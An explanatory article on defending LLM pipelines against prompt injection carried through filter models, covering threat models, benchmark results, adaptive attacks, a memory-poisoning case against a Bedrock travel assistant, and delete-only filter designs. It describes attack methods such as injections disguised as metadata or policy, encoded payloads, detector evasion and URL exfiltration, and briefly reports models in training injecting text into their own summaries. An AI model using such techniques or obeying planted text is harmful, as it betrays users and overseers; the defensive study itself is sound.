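# Limiting what an untrusted filter model can insert into a language model's context

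## Why a filter model can carry a prompt injection

A large language model reads a stretch of text, called its context, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many applications run two such models in sequence. A filter model reads a document, web page or email and passes a cleaned, shortened or structured version to a main model. The main model can act on that version by calling tools, which are functions that send mail, move money or change files. Trusted code, an ordinary deterministic program, calls both models and builds their contexts. Outsiders write much of what the filter reads, and some of it is prompt injection, which is text written to make whichever model reads it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

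### Instructions and data share one context

A user might ask an email assistant to summarize the morning's mail and list the messages that need an answer. In the simplest design, with no filter, trusted code fetches the messages, joins them to the developer's instructions and the user's request, and gives the model the result as one sequence of tokens. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses "prompt" for the trusted part, written by the system's designer, and "data" for the untrusted part, which comes from outside.

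That division records who wrote the words, but the model does not enforce it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how this differs from databases. A parameterised query in SQL, the standard database language, marks which part is data, and the database engine never executes that part, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, which includes instructions in an email as well as the developer's own. Training can make a model favour the developer's instructions, but that preference can fail on an unusual message.

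*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker doesn't interact with the application directly, but plants text where the application will read it. The attacker can put the text on a web page and wait for someone to retrieve it, or, more conveniently, send it in an email. The text can be white on a white background so that the user doesn't notice it.

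A prompt injection need not look like an attack either. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants wrote 208,095 distinct attack prompts against a simulated email assistant. The usual goal was to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. One successful entry reads like a chatty note from a colleague, "Nate", who says the boss is yelling, asks for a confirmation to go to a contact and promises pizza and beer. Such attacks also work outside contests. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how, in 2026, Johann Rehberger took over a widely used coding agent that he had asked to summarise a web page.

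### Why developers add a filter

Suppose the developer now puts a small model in front of the assistant. The developer asks it to summarise each email and leave out any instructions, and trusted code pastes its reply into the main model's context.

One reason to use a filter model is to save money, since a cheap model can condense long documents that would otherwise fill up an expensive model's context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with web pages. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), its fetch tool converted a page to Markdown, truncated the result at 100 KB and had a small, fast model use that text to answer the question at hand.

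Security is the other reason to filter a model's context. According to *PISanitizer* (2025), a sanitising filter should remove injected tokens quickly, before the main model sees them, without making the text less useful for the task. The filter can be a different model from the one it protects. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) stresses that such a filter needs no retraining and fits in front of any agent. The filter it describes scored very well on public benchmarks.

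The filter reads the same email the main model would have read. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) gives a typical sanitiser prompt. It tells the model to adopt a strong security mindset, then inserts the untrusted text, then asks for only the safe version. This places the untrusted text in the middle of the filter's context, as it would have been in the main model's. If language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, the filter is vulnerable to injection too.

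### Willison's argument, and the evidence since

The software developer Simon Willison made this argument in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), within days of the first public discussion of prompt injection. People were already proposing to run a classifier over the input or output and reject whatever looked like an attack. Willison's favourite reply was an injection by Marco Bueno with an extra sentence telling the detector to report that no injection had taken place.

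More generally, he argued that a defence that works 99% of the time is not a fix, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and find it. SQL injection has a remedy that works every time, and if a developer forgets to apply it, the repair is obvious. But when a developer uses a second model to patch a vulnerability in the first, nobody can tell how much of the vulnerability remains. He also expected false alarms, because an application that strips out injections could not translate a blog post about them. He wanted an enforced separation between instructions and untrusted input. In 2024 he added that system prompts, the separate instruction field that most vendors now offer, had not reliably provided one.

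Later experiments mostly support his view. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked four detectors using an automated search with access to each detector's confidence score and verdict. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious attempt to override anything. One presented deleting a file as company policy for rescheduling a meeting.

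The email contest gives stronger evidence for filters. A language model acting as judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the mail tool, while text classifiers caught 60 to 68%. Teams that beat the judge made about 506 submissions on average before their first success. Evading detection also weakened the attacks. The assistant called the tool in about 19% of the submissions that the defences detected, but in only 4% of those they missed. So a filter makes attacks harder. But email costs almost nothing to send, and nearly a third of the teams that tried still got past the judge on the level where the attack had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

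An attacker who fools a detector can only get a message let through. An attacker can do more with a filter that writes text, such as using the email to ask for a particular sentence in the summary. Even a faithful summary can carry the injection. If the filter summarizes Nate's note as "Nate asks you to send a confirmation to this address", the instruction reaches the main model's context without the slang that might have looked suspicious.

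Filters also tend to be small, which probably makes them more vulnerable to injection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model generate 500 new attack emails, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against the larger GPT-5.2. They caution that such comparisons between models are descriptive, since the models differ in many ways besides size.

### Three reasons to distrust a filter

In a hijacking, the attacker controls the email and, through it, the filter's reply. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes this as the work of an external adversary, who has no access to the system and can only alter what it reads. The paper calls this the most constrained of its threat models, but highly realistic.

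Language models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. A filter can invent a deadline or an address that no email contained. Greshake and colleagues point to embarrassing failures of early search chatbots that involved no attacker. Content can also go missing. Zyte, a web-scraping vendor that sells an alternative, describes a price that was visible in the browser but never reached Claude Code through its fetch tool, with no error or warning. Models can also write injections themselves. When an agent runs out of context space, it replaces its earlier context with notes called a compaction summary. Willison reported in 2026 that OpenAI had caught models in training writing injections into their own compaction summaries, though no outsider had attacked them.

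**Compromise.** Someone may have tampered with the filter's weights or with the company that serves it. Kim and colleagues describe backdoors that an attacker plants in a model and triggers during use, which they rate as the most severe threat but a less practical one. Unlike a hijacked filter, a compromised filter may misbehave on a harmless email, and it may behave perfectly throughout testing.

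Each kind of limit on the filter covers a different part of this list.

| Kind of limit | Hijacking | Mistakes | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the filter's prompt | Fails whenever the attacker's text prevails | Helps, without a guarantee | Useless |
| Output format that the model's supplier enforces on its own servers | Holds | Holds | Useless if the supplier is the problem |
| Check in the developer's trusted code | Holds | Holds | Holds |

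"Holds" means only that the output keeps to its permitted form; the content may still be false. A well-written request is enough for a developer who worries only about clumsy summaries. A limit that serves as a security boundary has to cover all three columns. In practice, this means assuming the filter is untrusted, so trusted code treats everything the filter returns as if the attacker had written it within the limits the code enforces. Even then, limiting the output can't stop a dishonest supplier from keeping a copy of the mail.

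### What can reach the main model

*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* documents both an enforced limit and a requested one in Claude Code's fetch tool. The tool's code cuts the text at 100 KB, and nothing on a web page can change that. The prompt also tells the small model to keep quotations under a "strict 125-character maximum", but this is only a request because it depends on the model complying.

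The security literature has moved towards enforcement. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider may always be able to misdirect, and recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, requiring that untrusted text be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in. It classes detectors and filters as heuristic defences that make attacks harder but guarantee nothing.

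For a pipeline with a filter in it, all this comes down to one question: whatever the filter writes, what can reach the main model? The answer is the set of possible outputs. Call the email *x* and the filter's reply *r*, and let *g*(*x*, *r*) be the text that trusted code places in the main model's context, which may be nothing at all. The possible outputs for that email are

*P*(*x*) = { *g*(*x*, *r*) : *r* is any string }.

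The filter's prompt, its training and its record in tests do not appear in the definition. Only the code does.

If the code inserts the reply unchanged, then *g*(*x*, *r*) = *r*, and *P*(*x*) contains every string up to the length limit. This is true of the email assistant above, however carefully its developer worded the request. At the other extreme, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and may return only yes or no. A hostile file can affect the agent only by being counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by submitting a real one.

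Counting the possible outputs is not enough, though. A detector that either passes or blocks an email has two, but one of them is the entire email, in the attacker's own words. So a reviewer has to consider the worst possible output, both for an honest email and for one an attacker wrote with the filter in mind. If code permits only deletions, every possible output is part of the original message, which keeps out invented text but may still let an injection through. With a fixed schema, the main model sees a completed form. It can also receive only the name of a value that it never reads, an approach that goes back to Willison's dual LLM pattern.

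### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Most published figures on prompt injection measure how often particular attacks worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes, with or without an attack present. Both measures are needed because a filter that deletes every email has an attack success rate of zero but prevents the system from completing any task that requires reading those emails.

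Many of the figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around simulated applications, with four task suites: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack, Travel and Banking. Each security test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's, such as sending money to another account, and places the injection where an outsider could plausibly have written it. The first release paired each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker task in the same suite, giving 629 tests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949. Eight more attacker tasks in Workspace, each paired with that suite's 40 user tasks, would account for exactly the 320 extra tests. This fits the account in *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government variant whose additional Workspace attacks have since been added to the main version.

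Ordinary code scores each test by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. They report benign utility (the share of user tasks solved with no attack present), utility under attack (the share of tests in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects) and the targeted attack success rate.

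These rates depend heavily on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences on AgentDojo: Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted and untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate was as low as 1% with the benchmark's stock attacks, but rose above 95% for both defences with a search that adapted to each one. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. A low success rate for stock attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will resist an attacker who has read its prompt and can keep sending emails until one works.

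## Finding where one model writes into another's context

A set of possible outputs applies at one place in a program, the line where trusted code puts one model's reply into another model's context. An email assistant with a single filter often has several such places, because the same program may also summarise long conversations, store memories and retry failed calls. An attacker needs only one of them to be open, so a strict limit on the email filter achieves little if a chat summary carries the same email in unchecked. The first step is therefore to list every place where one model's reply enters another's context.

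### Listing the write points

A write point is a place where one model's output enters another model's context. One way to find write points is to locate every call to a model, including calls inside wrapper functions, and follow the reply to each place that uses it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) applied this method to 496 call sites. The developer should also work backward from each model that can call tools, listing every string that trusted code joins into its context and tracing where each string came from. This second search catches replies that are stored in a database for weeks before another call loads them.

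A model can write into its own later context, for example when an assistant summarises its conversation. If that conversation contained a hostile email, the summary is untrusted too.

Developers can easily overlook chat history because they may not have written the code that summarises it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that the vast majority of popular agents rely on compaction summaries, in which a model's notes replace the earlier conversation. In *RECAP* (2026), the code inserts the model's entire reply as a new user message, which serves as a "handoff summary" for the next agent. Text that may derive from a web page therefore appears where the user's own words normally go.

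The wording around a summary can add to its authority. OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose prompts appear in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), introduces the summary as another language model's work and directs the model reading it to use it. The wrapper in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) presents the summary as the reading model's own work. One of that paper's prompts also calls for headings on the rules that apply and the approvals received, and an attacker whose email influences the summary would want to add an approval.

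Summaries can also do damage by leaving things out. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) is about summaries that drop side constraints. If the user said earlier never to write to anyone outside the company, and the summary omits this, the main model no longer has the rule. A reviewer also can't rely on the wording of the summary prompt, because there may be more than one. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) extracted eight compaction prompts from one version of Claude Code, and remote configuration determines which one is used.

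Other write points look like ordinary data handling. A sub-agent, a model that the main model starts for a side job, returns its report in the form of a tool result. Extracted fields such as a deadline or a company name are model output even when they are stored in a structured record. Error messages often quote the value that caused the error. If trusted code rejects a filter's reply and then sends the main model "invalid date" followed by the rejected text, that text still enters the main model's context.

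### Four questions for each write point

For every entry on the list, the developer should answer four questions:

- Who can write the input?
- What may pass?
- Who reads it?
- What can that reader do?

A list of who may have influenced a model's input has to include everyone whose text any earlier model read. For example, a model may write the summary of a conversation, but anyone who sent an email that came up in that conversation may have influenced the summary.

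The threat model in Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) is useful outside browsers too, for working out what the model that reads the text can do. Trail of Bits, a security firm, traces four kinds of data transfer: untrusted text entering the chat context, private data entering it from the user's accounts, chat data changing those accounts, and chat data leaving in outside requests. Untrusted text alone can plant false information. If the agent can also make outside requests, it can leak the conversation, and if it can read the user's accounts as well, it can leak those. An attacker can hide data in a web request, so Trail of Bits counts any tool that can make one as a way for data to leave, which includes a tool that only opens links.

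Suppose the email assistant can search the mailbox, send mail and open links, and the developer has turned on memory. Its inventory might look like this before anyone adds limits.

| Write point | Who can write the input | What may pass | Who reads it, and what it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an email | Anyone who can email the user | Any text | Main model: search, send, open links |
| Extracted fields | Anyone who can email the user | Any text, in every field typed as a string | Main model: the same |
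| Sub-agent's report on a linked page | The sender and whoever controls the page | Any text | Main model: the same |
| Error message | Anyone who can email the user | The rejected value | Main model: the same |
| Retry prompt | Anyone who can email the user | The rejected reply and the reason | Filter: write another reply |
| Summary of chat history | Anyone whose text entered the conversation | Any text, in place of the real history | Main model: the same, for the rest of the task |
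| Stored memory | Anyone whose text entered the conversation | Any text | Main model: the same, in later sessions |

A harmful string in the retry prompt can reach the main model in one more step, because the filter's next reply goes there, even though the filter itself has no tools. Stored memory is probably the worst entry in the table, since the attack continues after the user has deleted the email. The table also suggests some simple fixes. If the assistant doesn't need to open links while it sorts mail, trusted code can withhold that tool, so that no entry in the table can be used to send data out by opening a link.

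### A summary that became a standing instruction

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, Unit 42, demonstrates the attack on stored memory. The group built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents and turned on the memory feature. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation. Bedrock stores the summary and adds it to the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep memories for up to 365 days.

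The attacker publishes a web page containing hidden instructions and persuades the user to give the assistant the link. The assistant reads the page and answers normally, because the hidden text targets the summariser. When the session ends, the summariser receives a transcript that includes the page, which is the only part the attacker controls. Bedrock's template requires two topics, user goals and assistant actions, but allows the summariser to add others. In Unit 42's test, the summariser added a topic called something like "validation goal" and put the attacker's instructions there.

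Several days later, the user came back to book a trip. The assistant booked it, but also put the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address with its page-reading tool, without showing the user anything unusual.

This proof of concept used the default templates without Bedrock's optional guardrails. Amazon replied that its Guardrails feature, set to look for prompt attacks, protects against this effectively, and Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack. But Guardrails detects suspicious text and does not limit what a summary may contain. A few lines of trusted code that discarded every topic except the two required ones would have removed this payload whether or not anything detected it. The attacker would then have had to put the payload in "user goals", which is still free text, and the template's instruction to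 "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation" would have done little to help the defender.

### Filters that return a cleaned text

The usual first defence is a filter that reads the untrusted text and writes a clean version. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this design. Their Sanitizer is a language model placed between an agent and its tools. Its prompt contains the user's task, the tool's output and instructions to remove any injected instructions unrelated to the task, keep the original format and leave personal information in.

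The model replies in JSON with three fields: an explanation, a true-or-false verdict on whether the input was safe, and the sanitised output. Trusted code passes the sanitised output to the agent. That field can hold any string, even though the JSON makes the reply look like it follows a schema. A filter trained for the job, such as DataFilter, has the same problem unless trusted code also checks what it returns.

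On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and filter, the Sanitizer reduced attack success from 57.7% to 0% and raised utility under attack from 50.0% to 69.2%. Without an attack, utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 67.7% for what appears to be the same setting, so the drop is between about 9 and 15 percentage points. With the Sanitizer, the benchmark without attacks also took 3.3 times as long to run.

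Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute most of the lost utility to the agent. They found nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the filter in at least two of three runs. The filter had removed something the agent needed in only two of those tasks. In the other seven, the agent had the information it needed but still failed. This explanation seems to understate the filter's role a little, since the agent did better on the same tasks when it read the original text.

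### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues spend a large part of their paper on flaws in the tests, and they do not claim that the 0% result proves much.

Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information that the user's task depends on. In one test the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack text has replaced the amount and the account number, so even an agent that ignores the attack must fail. Some of the scoring is also too strict. When the task is to send Alice a summary of an article, the agent fails if Alice receives any additional message, even if the summary arrived. Fixing these problems raised the utility under attack of an undefended GPT-4o agent from 60.9% to 72.2%.

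Agent Security Bench, which tests agents on two-stage tasks, has a more serious flaw. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's plan whether or not the agent selected them, then counts a call to one of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from about 70% to 9%. The benchmark also returns the same tool results whatever the agent asks, so a model can get a perfect utility score by calling every tool.

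InjecAgent, which uses fixed tool responses, doesn't measure utility. Its attacks are also dated. The "enhanced" version, which adds an emphatic demand to ignore previous instructions, worked on GPT-4o in 3.8% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the plain version. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench to evaluate security, and instead use their corrected AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

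### What stronger attacks did to the Sanitizer

They then wrote stronger attacks and ran them on AgentDojo's Slack suite, trying a harder method only when an easier one had failed. The benchmark's existing attack never got past the Sanitizer. Seven prepared templates, which present the instruction as routine metadata and sometimes include an obvious decoy for the filter to remove, succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that knew about the defence then revised each failed attack up to ten times, using feedback from the filter. This raised the total success rate by 17.5 percentage points, to 30%.

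The PromptArmor defence, which has a model identify injections and then removes them by approximate matching, did much worse, at 75.5%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the Sanitizer robust by comparison, and it is, but 12.5 points came from templates that nobody had to adapt to each case. Ten revisions is also far fewer than the hundreds of submissions that successful teams in the email contest needed on average.

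One of the failures could only happen with a filter that rewrites text. The researchers hid an instruction in a hotel's reviews using an unusual encoding. The Sanitizer flagged the encoding and listed it as removed in its explanation field, but it had decoded the instruction into plain English in the sanitised output, and the agent made the reservation the attacker wanted. Trusted code should clearly not use the explanation as evidence that the filter did its job.

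Rewriting can also go wrong without an attacker. The same paper's second filter, the Minimizer, removes private information from the arguments an agent sends to its tools. In one benign test, the user wanted hotels in Paris and London for at most 500 a night. The Minimizer replaced the four hotel names in the agent's query with Le Meurice, the Ritz Paris, the Savoy and Claridge's.

### Why 0% is not a bound

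Let *s*(*y*) be the probability that the main model carries out the attacker's goal after reading the text *y*. When an attacker sends the email *x*, the chance of success is the average of *s* over whatever the filter happens to write. A benchmark estimates this average for emails that somebody wrote in advance. The figure that holds for any reply from the filter is a maximum:

max { *s*(*y*) : *y* ∈ *P*(*x*) }.

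If *P*(*x*) contains every string, the maximum is the main model's worst case over all possible text, just as if there were no filter. The Sanitizer can still output every injection that hijacked the undefended GPT-4o agent. It makes those outputs less likely for the attacks in the benchmark, but no code prevents them.

If future attacks were independent random draws from the same pool as AgentDojo's 949 tests, zero successes in those tests would put the true success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the tests in this comparison all use one style of attack, and a real attacker looks for a style that works. On the Slack suite, the attack success rate against the same filter rose from 0% to 30% when the attacker changed.

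When *P*(*x*) is narrow, a reviewer can find the worst case by inspection. For the invoice agent that receives only yes or no from each file, the reviewer has two cases to consider, and neither depends on how cleverly someone wrote the file.

### Sanitising only when an action looks suspicious

A rewriting filter that runs on everything is slow and sometimes removes useful text. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) runs such a filter only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message, and an untrusted passage seems to be the reason.

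To measure this, they remove one part of the context at a time. If *Y* is the proposed action, *C* the whole context and *X* a part of it, the influence of *X* is

Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*),

divided by the number of tokens in *Y*. Here *P*(*Y* | *C*) is a probability, which a smaller model estimates because commercial models often don't report it. In normal use, removing the user's request should make the action much less likely. If removing a product description matters more than removing the request, the description is probably giving the orders. A sanitiser then rewrites the description, trusted code blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, and the agent chooses again. Developers can adjust a margin to flag more passages or fewer.

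Kim, Parmar and colleagues tested this on DoomArena, using retail tasks in which the attacker can read the conversation and plant text in the product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. Utility without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and tasks took 1.38 times as long to run. PiGuard, a trained classifier, allowed 5.6% of attacks and reduced utility to 55.1%. The comparison doesn't include a filter that sanitises everything, so it can't show that selective sanitising is the better tradeoff. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer with GPT-4o against other attacks built with DoomArena, and it stopped all of them without reducing utility. The attacker in the CausalArmor tests adapts to the conversation, but *CausalArmor* raises the possibility that one who adapts to the influence test could do better, for instance by spreading an instruction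 over several passages so that none stands out.

The paper also contains what looks like a guarantee. Over *T* steps with *m* possible malicious actions, the probability of a successful attack is at most

*T* · *m* · exp(−(β + γ)).

β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when it sees no untrusted text, and γ measures how far the sanitised text favours the right action over a malicious one. The derivation assumes that γ is positive, in other words that the sanitiser worked, which is exactly what an attacker would try to prevent. Even then the bound can be empty. With ten steps and five malicious actions, it exceeds 1 unless β + γ is above 3.9.

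For a reviewer, CausalArmor is also looser than the Sanitizer in that the main model reads the original text first, and passages that the test doesn't flag stay in its context unchanged. Kim, Parmar and colleagues advise against using CausalArmor as a standalone defence.

### A checker that never reads the page

The models described so far all read the hostile text, which is how an attacker reaches them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a checker without that exposure. Chrome's planning model reads web pages and proposes actions, and Google assumes that a page may hijack it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then approves or rejects each proposed action by comparing it with the user's goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content.

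Parker claims that this prevents a web page from poisoning the critic "directly", but the page could still influence the critic through the planner, which reads the page and proposes the action. If the metadata includes the text of a message or a full web address, a hijacked planner may be able to pass a few words to the critic. The planner's proposal therefore belongs on the inventory, with the same four questions, and the metadata should include only what the check needs. A tool name, a site and an amount leave much less room for inserted text than a sentence explaining why the action is necessary.

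The critic also writes into the planner's context. After rejecting a plan, it sends feedback so the planner can revise it. This adds little risk if the feedback is a code from a fixed list, and more if the critic writes sentences that repeat parts of the proposal. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

The critic does not clean the planner's context. False information on a page can still mislead the planner, and the planner can still propose a bad action that happens to fit the user's request. Google does not report a success rate for the critic in this account, and it uses the critic alongside other controls, including a deterministic check that restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones. For the email assistant, a similar checker might compare the user's request for a list of messages with the main model's proposal to send one, and the mismatch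 would be enough reason to refuse.

### What to let through, in order of preference

After making the inventory, the developer has to choose a limit for each write point. The safest limit is the narrowest one that still lets the task work.

| What passes | Worst the main model can receive | What the application gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing from the filter | The main model can't use the content at all |
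| A reference | The name of a value it never reads | The main model can pass the value on, but can't reason about it |
| A schema | False entries in the developer's form | Answers to questions the form didn't anticipate |
| A deletion | The attacker's own words, or a misleading selection of someone else's | Translation, condensing and rewording |
| Free text | Any string | Little by design, though the filter can still lose or invent details |

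The filter model can pass nothing to the main model when the user only wants to read a summary, because trusted code can display the summary and keep it out of the main model's context. To forward an invoice to the accounts department, the main model needs a reference to the file. To list the messages that need an answer, it needs a yes or no for each. A question about the exact wording of a contract probably requires the filter to delete text from the contract, because nobody can write a form for every clause in advance. A schema with an unrestricted text field belongs in the last row, whatever its other fields are.

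There is little good data on how much each step reduces utility or adds delay. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that passes values by reference and enforces policies on their use, at 53.6% utility on AgentDojo without attacks, compared with 74.1% for the Sanitizer and 83.0% for no defence. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and give its published figure instead, so the gap of about 20 points between CaMeL and the Sanitizer is only a rough indication. In their timings on two suites under attack, CaMeL took 2.5 times as long as the Sanitizer. An application built around a few known tasks may lose less utility, since its developer can design the references and forms for those tasks.

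Chat history is the hardest entry to move up the table, because a long conversation has no obvious form. Trusted code can keep the user's messages word for word, which also preserves the constraints that summaries tend to drop. For the rest, many compaction methods only select parts of the existing text, according to *Context Compaction Theory*, so the model doing the compaction can delete text but not write it. Where free text is unavoidable, the limits have to apply to the model that reads it, which should have no way to send anything out and preferably no access to private data.

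## Allowing the filter only to delete or select text

Suppose a user asks about the early termination terms in a supplier's contract that arrived by email. A delete-only filter can drop parts of the contract before the main model reads it, but it can't add, change or reorder anything, because trusted code does the editing.

### Deleting by number

Trusted code splits the text into numbered segments, usually sentences, and sends them to the filter with the user's question. The filter replies with the numbers of the segments to remove. The trusted code then assembles the remaining segments from its own copy of the text.

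```
segments = split(source)
reply    = filter(question, numbered(segments))
remove   = parse_integers(reply)     // anything but integers: reject the reply
if remove has a number outside 1..n: reject the reply
output   = ""
for i = 1 to n:
    if i is not in remove:
        output = output + segment i of the source
```

Only the last line adds to the output, and it always adds a piece of the source. The counter only goes up, so the pieces stay in their original order even if the filter lists them out of order, and listing a number twice has no effect.

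If *K* is the set of numbers that code keeps, the possible outputs for the text *x* are

*P*(*x*) = { the segments *sᵢ* with *i* in *K*, in order : *K* is any subset of {1, …, *n*} }.

Every possible output of the filter consists of source segments, unchanged and in their original order, with some possibly left out. This holds even if the filter is careless, hijacked or compromised. A reviewer can confirm it by reading about ten lines of code.

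An attacker can write fake segment numbers into an email, such as a line that looks like the start of segment 12. The filter may then remove the wrong sentence, but a fake number can't be used to insert text. An injection in one email can also cause the filter to delete sentences from another email in the same call, so code should call the filter separately for each document.

The filter can just as well return the numbers of the parts to keep instead of those to delete. Selecting allows the same possible outputs as deleting, and it suits tighter limits because code can reject a selection that is too long.

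### What forty sentences allow

Suppose the supplier's email has 40 sentences. The filter keeps or deletes each one, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible outputs, or about 1.1 trillion. Nobody could read them all, but the supplier wrote every sentence in them. If the supplier never mentioned a bank account, the filter cannot pass an account number to the main model.

Five characters of plain text, at eight bits each, also amount to forty bits. A filter that may write any five characters therefore has as many possible replies as the one that can only delete or select text, but it can also invent facts. For example, it could write "$9000", a price that the supplier never quoted. Most free-text filters would need far more than five characters, and a 300-character summary has 2²⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

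For a question about one clause, the developer can restrict the selection much further. If the filter may keep at most three of the 40 sentences, there are 10,701 possible outputs. If it must keep one unbroken range and returns only the numbers of the first and last sentences, there are 821, counting the empty one. A range also omits nothing in between, so the main model never reads two sentences side by side that were apart in the original. A single range is probably the best form of the design for looking things up in a long document.

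A hijacked filter can still mislead the main model by leaving out a sentence that matters, even when the email itself is honest.

### Checking a reply that contains text

Some filters return the cleaned text instead of numbers. Trusted code can still ensure that the filter only deletes text by splitting the reply with the same splitter used on the source, then searching the source for each piece, starting after the previous match.

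```
pos = 1
for each piece in split(reply):
    while pos <= n and segment pos of the source is not piece: pos = pos + 1
    if pos > n: reject the reply
    pos = pos + 1
accept the reply
```

Taking the first match each time leaves the most source text for the remaining pieces, so this loop finds a valid match if one exists. It goes through the source only once.

The comparison has to use whole segments, because a check that compares single characters accepts almost anything. Suppose that letters and spaces occur independently, with the same frequencies in the attacker's command as in the email. With 26 letters and the space, the check would then find the next matching character after 27 characters on average. It would find a 60-character command "in" about 1,600 characters of ordinary email, or roughly 270 words.

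Checking text has drawbacks compared with asking for numbers. The filter has to write out everything it keeps, which is slow for a long contract, and a single curly quotation mark in place of a straight one makes the check fail. Sentence splitters also use neighbouring text, so they may split the shortened version differently from the original. These errors cause false rejections, which are safe but annoying. The check is most useful when the developer can't change a filter that already returns text.

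### A model trained to delete

DataFilter is a model trained to delete injected instructions from data. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 19,000 ordinary task examples. The developers inserted an instruction from one example into the data of another and trained the model to write out the data without the insertion. The model generates every word of the result, so only its training leads it to delete text rather than add it, and no code enforces this.

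In early versions, the model sometimes deleted an injection and then invented an ending for the text instead of copying the rest. The deletion left it at a point where writing a continuation came naturally. To fix this, the developers cut off the ends of some training examples so that the model learned to stop abruptly when its input did. Early versions could also repeat text endlessly, which the developers fixed by adding a new end marker.

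On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, DataFilter reduced the success rate of the benchmark's "important instructions" attack from 42.2% to 0.2%, and no standard attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Utility without an attack fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. The filter also reads the user's request, which is important for keeping harmless text. A preliminary version without the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction. The benchmark's data includes harmless instructions, such as an email containing a to-do list for the week.

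DataFilter did much worse with long documents. *PISanitizer* tested it on contexts of several thousand tokens with Llama-3.1-8B as the main model. In a task that asks which of 30 paragraphs a summary came from, DataFilter reduced accuracy without an attack from 100% to 33%. A filter that has to copy thousands of tokens to delete a few has many chances to make a mistake, but the paper suggests instead that the trained model generalises poorly to long inputs.

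A sentence-level subsequence check on DataFilter's output would reject some correct outputs. In 60% of DataFilter's training insertions, the injected text was placed at a random point between two tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. Correctly removing it restores the original sentence, but the check would reject that sentence because it isn't a single segment of the contaminated source. A word-level check would accept the restored sentence, but it would also accept new sentences made by deleting words from the source.

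### How large a segment should be

Take this honest message from a colleague:

> Please ignore the earlier draft. Marta will forward the signed contract on Monday. If anything is unclear, write to legal@example.com.

A filter that can delete single words can turn the message into "Please forward the signed contract to legal@example.com" with two deletions. Every word comes from the message, in the original order, but the colleague never gave that command. The filter can also delete a "not". If the segments are tokens or characters, it can shorten a number, such as 15000 to 1500.

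Making the filter delete only whole sentences prevents this, but deletions can still change the meaning. For example, a document might say "Arden's invoice arrived on Monday. Brill's invoice arrived on Tuesday. Please pay it today." If the filter deletes the second sentence, "it" refers to Arden's invoice, and the main model may pay the wrong company. If each company has its own paragraph and the filter can only delete whole paragraphs, the request to pay stays with the right invoice.

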